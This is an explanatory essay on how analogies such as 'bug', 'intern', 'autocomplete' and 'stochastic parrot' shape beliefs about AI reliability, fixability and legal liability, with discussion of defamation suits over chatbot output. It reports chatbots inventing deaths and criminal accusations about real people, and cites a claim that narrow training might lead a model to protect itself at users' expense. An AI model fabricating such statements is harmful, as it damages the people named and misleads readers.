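# How Everyday Analogies Shape Public and Policymaker Beliefs About AI Reliability

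## What an analogy implies about faults and repairs

An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the target, through a familiar one, the source. People who have not studied artificial intelligence (AI) often judge it by analogy, after hearing that a chatbot is like a phone's autocomplete, a parrot, an intern or a program with bugs. Each analogy has implied claims, which are conclusions that follow from the comparison but that nobody has stated. Someone who accepts that a chatbot is like an intern also accepts, usually without noticing, a view of how often it will go wrong, whether anyone can fix it and who is to blame for its errors. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so a false implied claim can mislead many people, including lawmakers.

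Suppose a father asks a pharmacy website's chatbot how much fever syrup to give his young daughter, and it replies, in a clear and friendly sentence, with twice the right dose. This case is invented, but according to the United Nations panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

One person who hears of the wrong dose calls it a bug, a mistake a programmer made in the program. On this view, someone can find the faulty line, correct it and release a new version that gives the right dose. If anyone is at fault, it is the software company, and the pharmacy that bought the software looks like another victim.

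Another person says the same chatbot, in giving the same wrong dose, slipped up the way an intern would. Beginners make occasional mistakes, and nobody expects to train them out of it quickly, so a sensible employer checks their work before it reaches a customer. Under this analogy, the remedy is to have a pharmacist read the chatbot's answers, and the pharmacy is to blame for letting a beginner work alone.

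### How a comparison carries claims across

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of how listeners draw conclusions like these from a comparison. She began by observing that good analogies do not need much overall resemblance. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something else, even though they differ in size, shape, colour and substance.

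Her theory divides what people know about a thing into attributes and relations. An attribute concerns one object (the sun is yellow), while a relation links two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). If the source contains objects b₁, b₂ and so on, and the target contains t₁, t₂ and so on, a listener interprets the analogy by these rules:

- Pair the objects: bᵢ → tᵢ.
- Drop the attributes: A(bᵢ) does not become A(tᵢ).
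- Try to keep the relations: R(bᵢ, bⱼ) → R(tᵢ, tⱼ).
- Prefer relations that hang together in a system, R′(R₁(bᵢ, bⱼ), R₂(bₖ, bₗ)), where R′ is a relation between relations, such as "causes".

Gentner calls the preference for connected systems "systematicity." It explains why people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than." Mass, unlike heat, belongs to the same system as attraction and orbit.

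The word "bug" implies a small causal system of this kind, in which a faulty line causes the wrong output and correcting the line causes the right one. To apply it to the chatbot, a listener has to assume that something inside the chatbot corresponds to the faulty line, though nobody has said that such a thing exists. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these additions "candidate inferences" and stresses that they are not guaranteed to be true. A listener still has to check that they are consistent with one another, that they do not contradict what is already known about the target and, where there is a goal, that they are relevant to it. This check depends on what the listener knows. An engineer who trains language models can reject the idea of a faulty line at once, but a parent or a member of parliament may not know enough to test it.

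A rival theory gives goals a larger role. In 1985, Holyoak defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. If he was right, a lawyer looking for a defendant and an engineer looking for a repair may draw different conclusions from the same word.

People mostly ignore surface features when they interpret an analogy, but these features still affect which analogies come to mind. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to argue a case persuasively in situations that matched the plots of films they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on the film, compared with 30% when it did not. A chatbot writes like a person, which may be part of the reason people compare it to an intern or assistant.

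The choice of analogy also affects what a listener overlooks. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson showed this with the way English speakers talk about arguments as war. People attack a position, defend a claim, and win or lose. This vocabulary highlights the contest and hides the cooperation, since each side also spends time understanding the other. Lakoff and Johnson's approach is among the most widely used in research on AI metaphors, according to *Metaphors for AI*, a survey on the blog Making Science Public. In the pharmacy example, "bug" highlights the company that wrote the software and hides the business that put it in front of customers, while "intern" does roughly the opposite.

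According to Making Science Public's summary of their 2025 paper on radiology, Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch object to calling diagnostic software an "assistant", "ally" or "friend", because these words credit a machine with moral agency and shift responsibility away from the doctor. They find that "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. Other scholars distrust "tool" as well. A companion post, *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, quotes the criticism that it is "perhaps the most insidious metaphor", because it presents a system full of its makers' values as neutral. These arguments are about what the words imply, and separate experiments test whether wording changes beliefs.

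### What a language model is

Whether a claim implied by an analogy is true depends on the system being described. The pharmacy's chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the training of such a model into pre-training and post-training.

In pre-training, developers collect enormous amounts of text and split it into tokens, short chunks that are often only a few characters long. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. It takes in a series of tokens and predicts the next one. When the prediction is off, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens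 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. To write an answer, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A conventional dosing program would hold a table of medicines, and someone could look up a wrong figure and correct it. A language model has no such table, and no one writes it a rule about fever syrup. What it has learned about medicine is spread across weights that it also uses for French grammar and cake recipes. The United Nations panel points out that because models learn patterns in text, they produce fluent text more easily than factual text. Users often treat confident wording as a sign that the facts are right.

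A model fresh from pre-training can continue text, and post-training makes it much better at answering questions. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward follows people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming, it depends on whether the answer is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has improved their results most on problems where each step can be checked.

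The model is also only one component of the product. Developers add filters, web access and other software, and the pharmacy may add its own instructions and a list of its stock. The wrong dose could have come from the model, from an outdated stock list that the model copied accurately, or from the lack of a filter to send dosing questions to a pharmacist. The software around the model is ordinary code with ordinary bugs, so the person who said "bug" may be right.

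### Reliability and fixability

Reliability is easy to confuse with fixability. Reliability is how often a system does what its user needs and how predictable its failures are. Fixability is whether anyone can remove or reduce a kind of failure, how they can do it, and how much money or effort it takes. A leaflet with a misprinted dose is wrong every time, but one reprint corrects it, whereas no known measure eliminates the last few errors of a good pharmacist, who is almost never wrong.

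Two chatbots that each answer 90 of 100 dosing questions correctly can still differ in reliability. One always gets the same ten medicines wrong, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of error on every question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that distinguishes them. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first chatbot therefore scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. A pharmacist can block the first chatbot's answers about those ten medicines, but has no comparable remedy for the second, which can make an error on any question.

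Rabanser and colleagues adopted four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, here meaning limited harm when something fails. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Confidence matched success more closely and rule violations became rarer, but repeated runs of the same task still often ended differently. The tests used only two benchmarks and covered agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, so the figures do not transfer directly to a chatbot that answers questions. They are still evidence against assuming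 that reliability improves as much as capability.

The evidence on fixability is mixed as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, concludes that current techniques lower failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Repairs can also have side effects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, says that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. It gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might generalise to protecting itself at the user's expense. Anthropic presents this as its understanding and reports no experiment, but if it is right, retraining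 a model is quite unlike correcting one line in a program.

### Four questions for every comparison

A reader can work out what an analogy implies about faults and repairs by asking four questions, then compare each answer with the facts about the system.

- Is failure a rare fault or part of normal working? A misprint is a fault in a process that normally gets the figure right. A weather forecast that misses one day in ten is working as it should. A language model produces right and wrong doses by the same procedure, which is a reason to count its errors as part of normal working. That alone does not make them frequent.
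- Can its cause be found and removed? Finding and removing come apart more often than the word "repair" suggests. Developers may reduce a kind of error through post-training without ever learning where in the weights it arose.
- Who is placed to prevent it? The developer controls the training, the pharmacy decides whether the chatbot may discuss doses at all, and the father could read the label on the bottle. He is badly placed if the chatbot sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers.
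- Who should answer for it? The law does not always pick the party best able to prevent the harm. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability does not. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective goods, and vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's slip even if the employer did nothing wrong.

### Maas's review of AI analogies

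Comparisons for AI go far beyond bugs and interns. In 2023, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI policy, surveyed 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (the table has 56 rows). He sorted them into five groups by subject and noted which issues each one raises for policymakers.

| Group | What the analogies describe | Rows | Examples and the issues they emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|
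| Essence | What AI is | 13 | Software: likelihood of bugs. Black box: opacity, lack of accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | 9 | Pattern-matcher (autocomplete, stochastic parrot): bias, fundamental limits. Complex adaptive system: unpredictability, fragility in unusual cases |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | 10 | Tool: reliability and engineering. Animal: some autonomy without full competence, legal liability |
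| Function | How people use AI | 15 | Advisor: accuracy, privacy, duties to the user. Judge: due process, bias |
| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side effects | 9 | Societal pollutant: damage to online information. Source of unanticipated risks: preparation for rare disasters |

Most of the rows have little to do with faults. A comparison with nuclear weapons or electricity conveys how much is at stake or how widely AI will spread, but not whether a wrong dose on Tuesday will recur on Wednesday. The rows that do bear on faults have different implications. "Software" suggests errors that somebody can correct, while "pattern-matcher" suggests limits that no correction will remove. "Black box" suggests that nobody can tell, and Maas adds that it can play down the human decisions behind a system. The intern has no row, though it appears in later collections. Making Science Public describes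 a shift between 2024 and 2025 from crystal balls and oracles towards more critical images such as funhouse mirrors and snake oil. That impression comes from two lists with admittedly fuzzy boundaries, drawn up with the help of a chatbot, rather than from a count of what people say.

Maas argues that analogies influence a technology at five stages between invention and law. They affect which technologies people build. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, ideological campaigns against cybernetics led philosophers to reject comparing humans with machines, and researchers came to treat computers as aids to thought rather than as possible thinkers. Analogies also help determine which academic fields study a technology's effects, and which of those effects reach the political agenda. Campaigners who emphasized the bodily injuries from blinding lasers and landmines had more success than later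 campaigners against "killer robots".

Once an issue is on the agenda, the analogy favours some policy instruments over others. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's argument, gives "product" as an analogy regulators are likely to choose. It fits AI into existing product safety rules, but can draw attention away from risks during development and from harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries.

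The support for these stages is mostly historical cases and other scholars' interpretations, in which the analogy was seldom the only influence. The Soviet campaigns, for instance, were anti-American as well as hostile to a particular idea about machines. Maas does not regard the analogy's influence as absolute.

He finds analogy most deeply rooted at the last stage, in legislation and the courts, because judges, especially in common-law countries, habitually decide new cases by likening them to old ones. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics of that description preferred the analogy of an art inspector who measures every picture, which would favour the companies. In the United States, liability for chatbots' false statements may depend largely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency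 Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but is responsible for what the chatbot produces if the court regards it as a provider of content.

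## AI as autocomplete

Autocomplete suggests the next word on a phone keyboard or finishes a query in a search box. People who call a chatbot autocomplete are saying that it works by guessing what comes next, but they also imply other things, mostly about its quality. Most phone users have seen autocomplete make an absurd suggestion, so a listener may infer that a chatbot makes mistakes routinely, that this can't be fully fixed, that it will never be very capable, and that anyone who relies on it has only themselves to blame.

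### From phone keyboards to ChatGPT

Critics were comparing language models to autocomplete within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the models "turbocharged versions of autocomplete" to distinguish them from search engines. A search engine's operators can update a single entry in its index, but a language model has no such entry.

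In March 2023 the writer Cory Doctorow explicitly linked AI to phone autocomplete in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. Five years earlier he had started a text asking whether his babysitter was "free to sit", and his Android phone suggested finishing it with "on my face". He judged modern autocomplete "every bit as unreliable". His example was Alexander Hanff, who got a ChatGPT response stating that he was dead, with a plausible link to an obituary that The Guardian had never published.

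Doctorow could see that the phone's suggestion was absurd, and he did not have to send it. A person accepts or rejects each word a phone keyboard suggests, but no one checked ChatGPT's text in this way when it made up Hanff's death and the link to his obituary. A reader who didn't know Hanff could not have spotted the error from the text alone.

Other writers added an adjective to "autocomplete." *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), a blog post at The Cleverest, conceded that language models might one day lead to something greater, but called them "basically just spicy autocomplete" for now. OSNews, a technology news site, called ChatGPT and its rivals "a glorified autocomplete" in a warning against hype. An essay in Fortune (2023) applied the comparison to people. The writer felt sure of not being a robot until an email program or a phone guessed the next word correctly.

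In *Against LLM Reductionism*, published in March 2023, Erich Grunewald objected to describing language models as "just" autocomplete. He granted that the comparison contains some truth, but argued that it implies further claims that are false or unproven, such as that models only memorise and cannot handle cases unlike their training data. He cited evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and can hold representations of the world similar to people's.

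### What is literally true

As a description of how text comes out of a language model, the comparison is accurate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product of the separate steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any source of text, including a careful pharmacist whose wording varies from day to day. Writing one piece at a time therefore doesn't limit how good the text can be. The quality depends on how the system arrives at each probability, and a chatbot does this very differently from a keyboard's autocomplete.

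A keyboard estimates what people tend to type. Post-training shifts a chatbot's probabilities toward answers that developers have rewarded as correct or preferred, so the most likely next token may no longer be the one an average web page would contain. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Later predictions depend on those steps, so the model can use an earlier result or correct a mistake. A product can also call on other software. If the pharmacy's chatbot looks up fever syrup in a dosing database, the figure comes from the database, and the model has to request the right entry and copy it accurately.

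The economist Gary Smith calls language models "stochastic text predictors—nothing more" in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*, published by Mind Matters in January 2026. He still sees promise in extensive post-training by experts, and he praises the tax program TurboTax for using a language model to talk to customers while relying on experts for the calculations.

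### Does good prediction require understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts the autocomplete description but doesn't think it shows that chatbots lack intelligence. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he agreed that chatbots are trying to predict the next word, then added, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." He applied the same reasoning to people in an interview with WNYC Studios, saying that choosing the next word while writing involves more or less everything the writer has ever learned.

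Keyboard autocomplete can finish "thank you very" from word frequencies alone, but a system that correctly finishes "4,817 × 3,962 =" must have either memorised the answer or calculated it. There are far too many products to memorise, so training for accurate prediction favours a network that has learned to multiply, though it may also produce one that uses a shortcut that works only for some multiplications.

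Hinton's own evidence was GPT-4's answer to a riddle. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and that repainting the yellow ones would waste resources. A phone keyboard's autocomplete could not do this, but one correct answer does not show how often GPT-4 would solve similar riddles.

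The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, drew on his experience of research meetings. Much of what he says in them comes from association, as when a colleague's problem reminds him of an earlier one and he describes it. This is often useful, and he can do it with only a shallow grasp of the problem. Careful reasoning feels different to him and takes deliberate effort. He concludes that training a system to predict well does not necessarily make it understand. A reader commented that Hinton had simply asserted that good prediction requires understanding. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT lacks understanding could take its success as proof that a system can predict well without it.

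These objections count against the claim that prediction must produce understanding, but not against the more modest claim that it can produce abilities well beyond tracking word frequencies. Hinton said at a conference reported by Research & Development World that a model predicts from features of all the words in the context, through many layers of a network, and so is "not just autocomplete".

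### Do errors have to compound?

A mathematical argument seems to show that any system that writes piece by piece must fail at long tasks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, popularised the argument in lectures in 2023. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that all n steps succeed is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

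The arithmetic is correct, but real systems often break its assumptions. One assumption is that nobody ever repairs an error. A programmer who mistypes a line sees the program fail, fixes the line and carries on, and an AI agent that can run its own code is able to do the same. If the system notices and repairs a share c of its errors, and the repairs introduce no new ones, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%:

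| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that corrects nine in ten of its errors can take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. That chance still falls as tasks get longer, because some errors go uncorrected, but it falls more slowly.

The assumption that errors are independent is just as doubtful. If a system gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and makes no errors in the rest, its error rate per step is still 1%, but it succeeds at 99% of its tasks. Linked errors can also do harm. If a model has learned the wrong dose for fever syrup, it will probably approve that dose when it checks its own answer. Checking with a pharmacist or a dosing table is more likely to catch the mistake, because the information comes from a different source.

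Even a 37% success rate can be enough when an outside check is exact and easy to run. Ten independent attempts have about a 99% chance of including at least one success, and the check identifies it. Programmers can check code with tests, though these can miss faults, and mathematicians can check formal proofs with programs such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows.

### Ability and reliability in 2026

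The supposed ceiling on AI's ability has also held up worst in mathematics and software. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. The next month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. The proof had been checked in Lean, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The model could not have copied the result from its training data, since nobody had found it before. Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which would be very hard to explain if every small error made the whole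 task fail.

None of this shows whether the father should trust the chatbot about fever syrup. Researchers need only one correct proof, so they can run a model many times and publish the attempt that passes the checker. The father sees one answer and has no way to check it. A model can therefore be more capable than it is reliable, as Rabanser and colleagues found in their tests.

Smith found the same gap in informal tests. He asked Google's Gemini 3, since superseded, for a drawing of a possum with five body parts labelled. The labels were right on two successive days, but after he had tried some variations, the original request produced wrong ones. His test was small and involved drawing as well as language, but he points out that a customer-service bot with the same weakness could answer identical questions correctly for one customer and wrongly for the next. Smith blames text prediction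 for such lapses. They are good evidence of inconsistency but weak evidence of how limited a system's best performance is, because a system can be inconsistent at easy tasks and still solve very hard ones.

### Search suggestions in court

Courts ruled on search autocomplete long before anyone sued over a chatbot. In Germany, a company and its founder sued Google because its search box suggested the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud" after the founder's name. The Federal Court of Justice decided in May 2013 that such suggestions could violate personality rights. It reasoned that users would expect a real connection between the name and the added word, and it treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's software produced them. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, and would be liable only if it learned of a specific violation and failed to act.

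American courts reached a different result under Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, describes two cases in which federal trial courts protected search engines from claims over suggested search terms. In one, the search engine had paired a woman's name with the drug Levitra. The courts reasoned that the content came from other websites and users, since a suggestion shows only that they have connected the name with the term.

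The German judges attributed autocomplete suggestions to Google, while the American judges attributed them to the public. So even if a chatbot were exactly like autocomplete, the comparison would not settle who is liable for the chatbot's errors.

### Section 230 and generated text

The same briefing contains the clearest official use of the comparison. After likening ChatGPT to a search engine, the Congressional Research Service calls autocomplete "another potential analogy", because some generative AI predicts plausible text from a prompt and patterns in its training data. If courts accepted the analogy, they could extend the Levitra reasoning to chatbots.

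The briefing also gives reasons why immunity might not apply. Many courts deny it to a service that materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Google kept its protection in one case because it had only trimmed spaces and changed fonts in a search result. Another website lost its protection because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records. A chatbot that invents an accusation looks closer to the second case, since no other party wrote the false statement. The Levitra reasoning depends on somebody else having made the connection first, and nobody has when a model makes something up. The Congressional Research Service takes no side and expects the outcome to vary with the product and the claim.

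Other officials have argued about who creates the text without comparing AI to autocomplete. During a February 2023 Supreme Court hearing about social media recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected". ZDNET's *ChatGPT's latest challenger* also quotes his next words, "Let's assume that's right." His remark was a premise for a question about recommendations and is not binding on any court.

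In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove any Section 230 immunity for generative AI and let injured Americans sue (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*). Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*). Later written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the existing law already excludes chatbots, because the output of ChatGPT or Claude is not information from "another", but asked Congress to say so before lower courts decided otherwise. When the committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, Lima-Strong (2026, *Transcript*) saw little or no sign of agreement on how to change the law.

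Outside government, ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) argued that Congress should extend the protection to AI-generated content, warning that lawsuits would stifle innovation. Other commentators have leaned the other way. One told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not cover such content, and pointed out that the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed it when sued. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discussed why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, a few days after a ruling in one of the first large defamation suits over claims a chatbot had made up.

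### Walters v. OpenAI

On 19 May 2025, a Georgia state court issued the leading American decision on a chatbot's false statement. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

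Commentators and OpenAI's lawyers explained the technology in terms close to autocomplete. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) told readers that ChatGPT, unlike a search engine, predicts text that the user would like to see. In its defence brief, OpenAI described language models as programs that learn patterns in language "to predict responses to a person's request". In the reasons quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), the court relied on what Riehl knew and what OpenAI had done, not on a comparison with autocomplete.

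The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give fictional answers, had seen repeated warnings, and was using a version with a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes, he had established that the accusation was false.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce falsehoods. The autocomplete view supports much the same argument, because if errors are part of how the product normally works, the blame falls on the decision to release it. The court answered that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for any mistaken output however careful it was. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he offered none.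 As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The ruling makes a reader's beliefs about reliability part of the legal test. The more people think of chatbots as unreliable text predictors, the harder it becomes to show that anyone took a false statement as fact. Goldman observes that if warnings alone can defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. However, Tedone (2026) argues in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that the court's assumption will be harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more and check them less. She adds that a similar claim in England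 could fail for another reason, since claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement.

### Starbuck v. Google

Later plaintiffs have brought stronger facts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after a chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 outputs from its AI products, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. Google did not claim that any of the outputs were true.

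Google relied on Walters when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused on 24 July. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. Starbuck also said that he had alerted Google before the 22 outputs appeared and that Google had done nothing. Adams was deciding only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, and Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. She did not mention Section 230 or autocomplete.

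One part of the dispute nevertheless depends on what kind of thing a chatbot is. Starbuck's evidence includes text in which Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as autocomplete would see both admissions as likely continuations of a conversation with an angry user, and Google argued that they were unreliable. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the system could track its users, review its own programming and report on both accurately. The two sides can now investigate whether it had access to any such records.

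## AI as a stochastic parrot

Calling a chatbot a stochastic parrot goes further than calling it autocomplete. To parrot is to repeat words without understanding them, and "stochastic" means random, but with definite odds. The Substack essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates this kind of randomness with poker. Nobody can predict a player's starting cards in one hand of Texas hold 'em, but over many hands each combination turns up at a steady rate. Someone who accepts the parrot comparison may infer that a chatbot only recycles what people have already written, that it is right by luck, and that future versions will be no different.

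### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when they wrote the paper. Bender names two similar earlier phrases, the philosopher Regina Rini's "statistical parrot" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "randomized parrots".

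Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is about whether the benefits of larger models justified the expense and harm. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. Training large models takes a lot of money and energy, and that energy use contributes to climate change, which does most harm to people who gain little from English-language software. The datasets had also become too large for anyone to document, and they heavily overrepresented some groups. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

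"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains the parrot comparison in the sixth of its eight sections. It first says that text from a language model is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. It then defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

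"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns mainly about how readers will treat text generated by language models. People assume that a fluent sentence comes from someone who means it and will answer for it. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview published as a journal article, Bender recalls that the authors felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020, most people used language models inside other systems, for instance to choose the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording, and few used them to write. The term "large language model" was not yet common. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that its own 2019 report on BERT never used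 it.

### The octopus argument

The claim about meaning rests on a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

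The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, though A may accept a compliment as a reply. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, a request Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail.

They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it:

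M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which expression e can convey intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Training only on text gives a model many examples of e but none of i, so they argue that the model has nothing from which to learn the relation.

The journalist Elizabeth Weil introduced the octopus to a wider public in a 2023 profile of Bender for New York magazine. By then, chatbots could give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller had already argued that when the octopus's messages succeed, A supplies the meaning by making sense of them. They may be right about where the meaning comes from, but if A follows the advice and the bear runs away, the advice was still good, and their example had suggested that the octopus's advice would not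 be.

The argument also assumes a system that learns from text alone. Many newer models also train on images, and post-training can reward a model for writing code that runs correctly, which depends on more than how the code reads. In the 2025 interview, Bender answers that people will overestimate whatever link a model has between words and images, because they do much of the interpreting themselves. That warning is fair, but she concedes that a model may have some such link, which the octopus did not.

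### How the phrase spread

Google's actions made the paper famous before its authors presented it. Gebru left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. In February 2021 Google fired another author, Margaret Mitchell, whom the published version lists as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

The press covered the dispute long before it took an interest in the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender's selected list of coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, has 34 entries, of which 14 date from before April 2021. None of those 14 headlines contains the phrase, and most are about Google, Gebru or ethics. On the list, the phrase first appears in a Spanish headline in September 2021 and in an English one in November 2023, when The New Yorker asked whether a toddler was a stochastic parrot.

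Between those two headlines, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people began reading the kind of text the paper had warned about. Days later, in December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) interprets the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined Altman's claims for the product. The tweet also changed the subject from how a program works to whether people are any different. Bender answers that people always experience the form of language together with its meaning, which describes the experience of reading well but can't establish what happens inside a network.

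Gebru and her co-authors kept using the phrase. On 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, they held an anniversary event called Stochastic Parrots Day, which is now on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers* reported that they considered the paper more relevant than ever.

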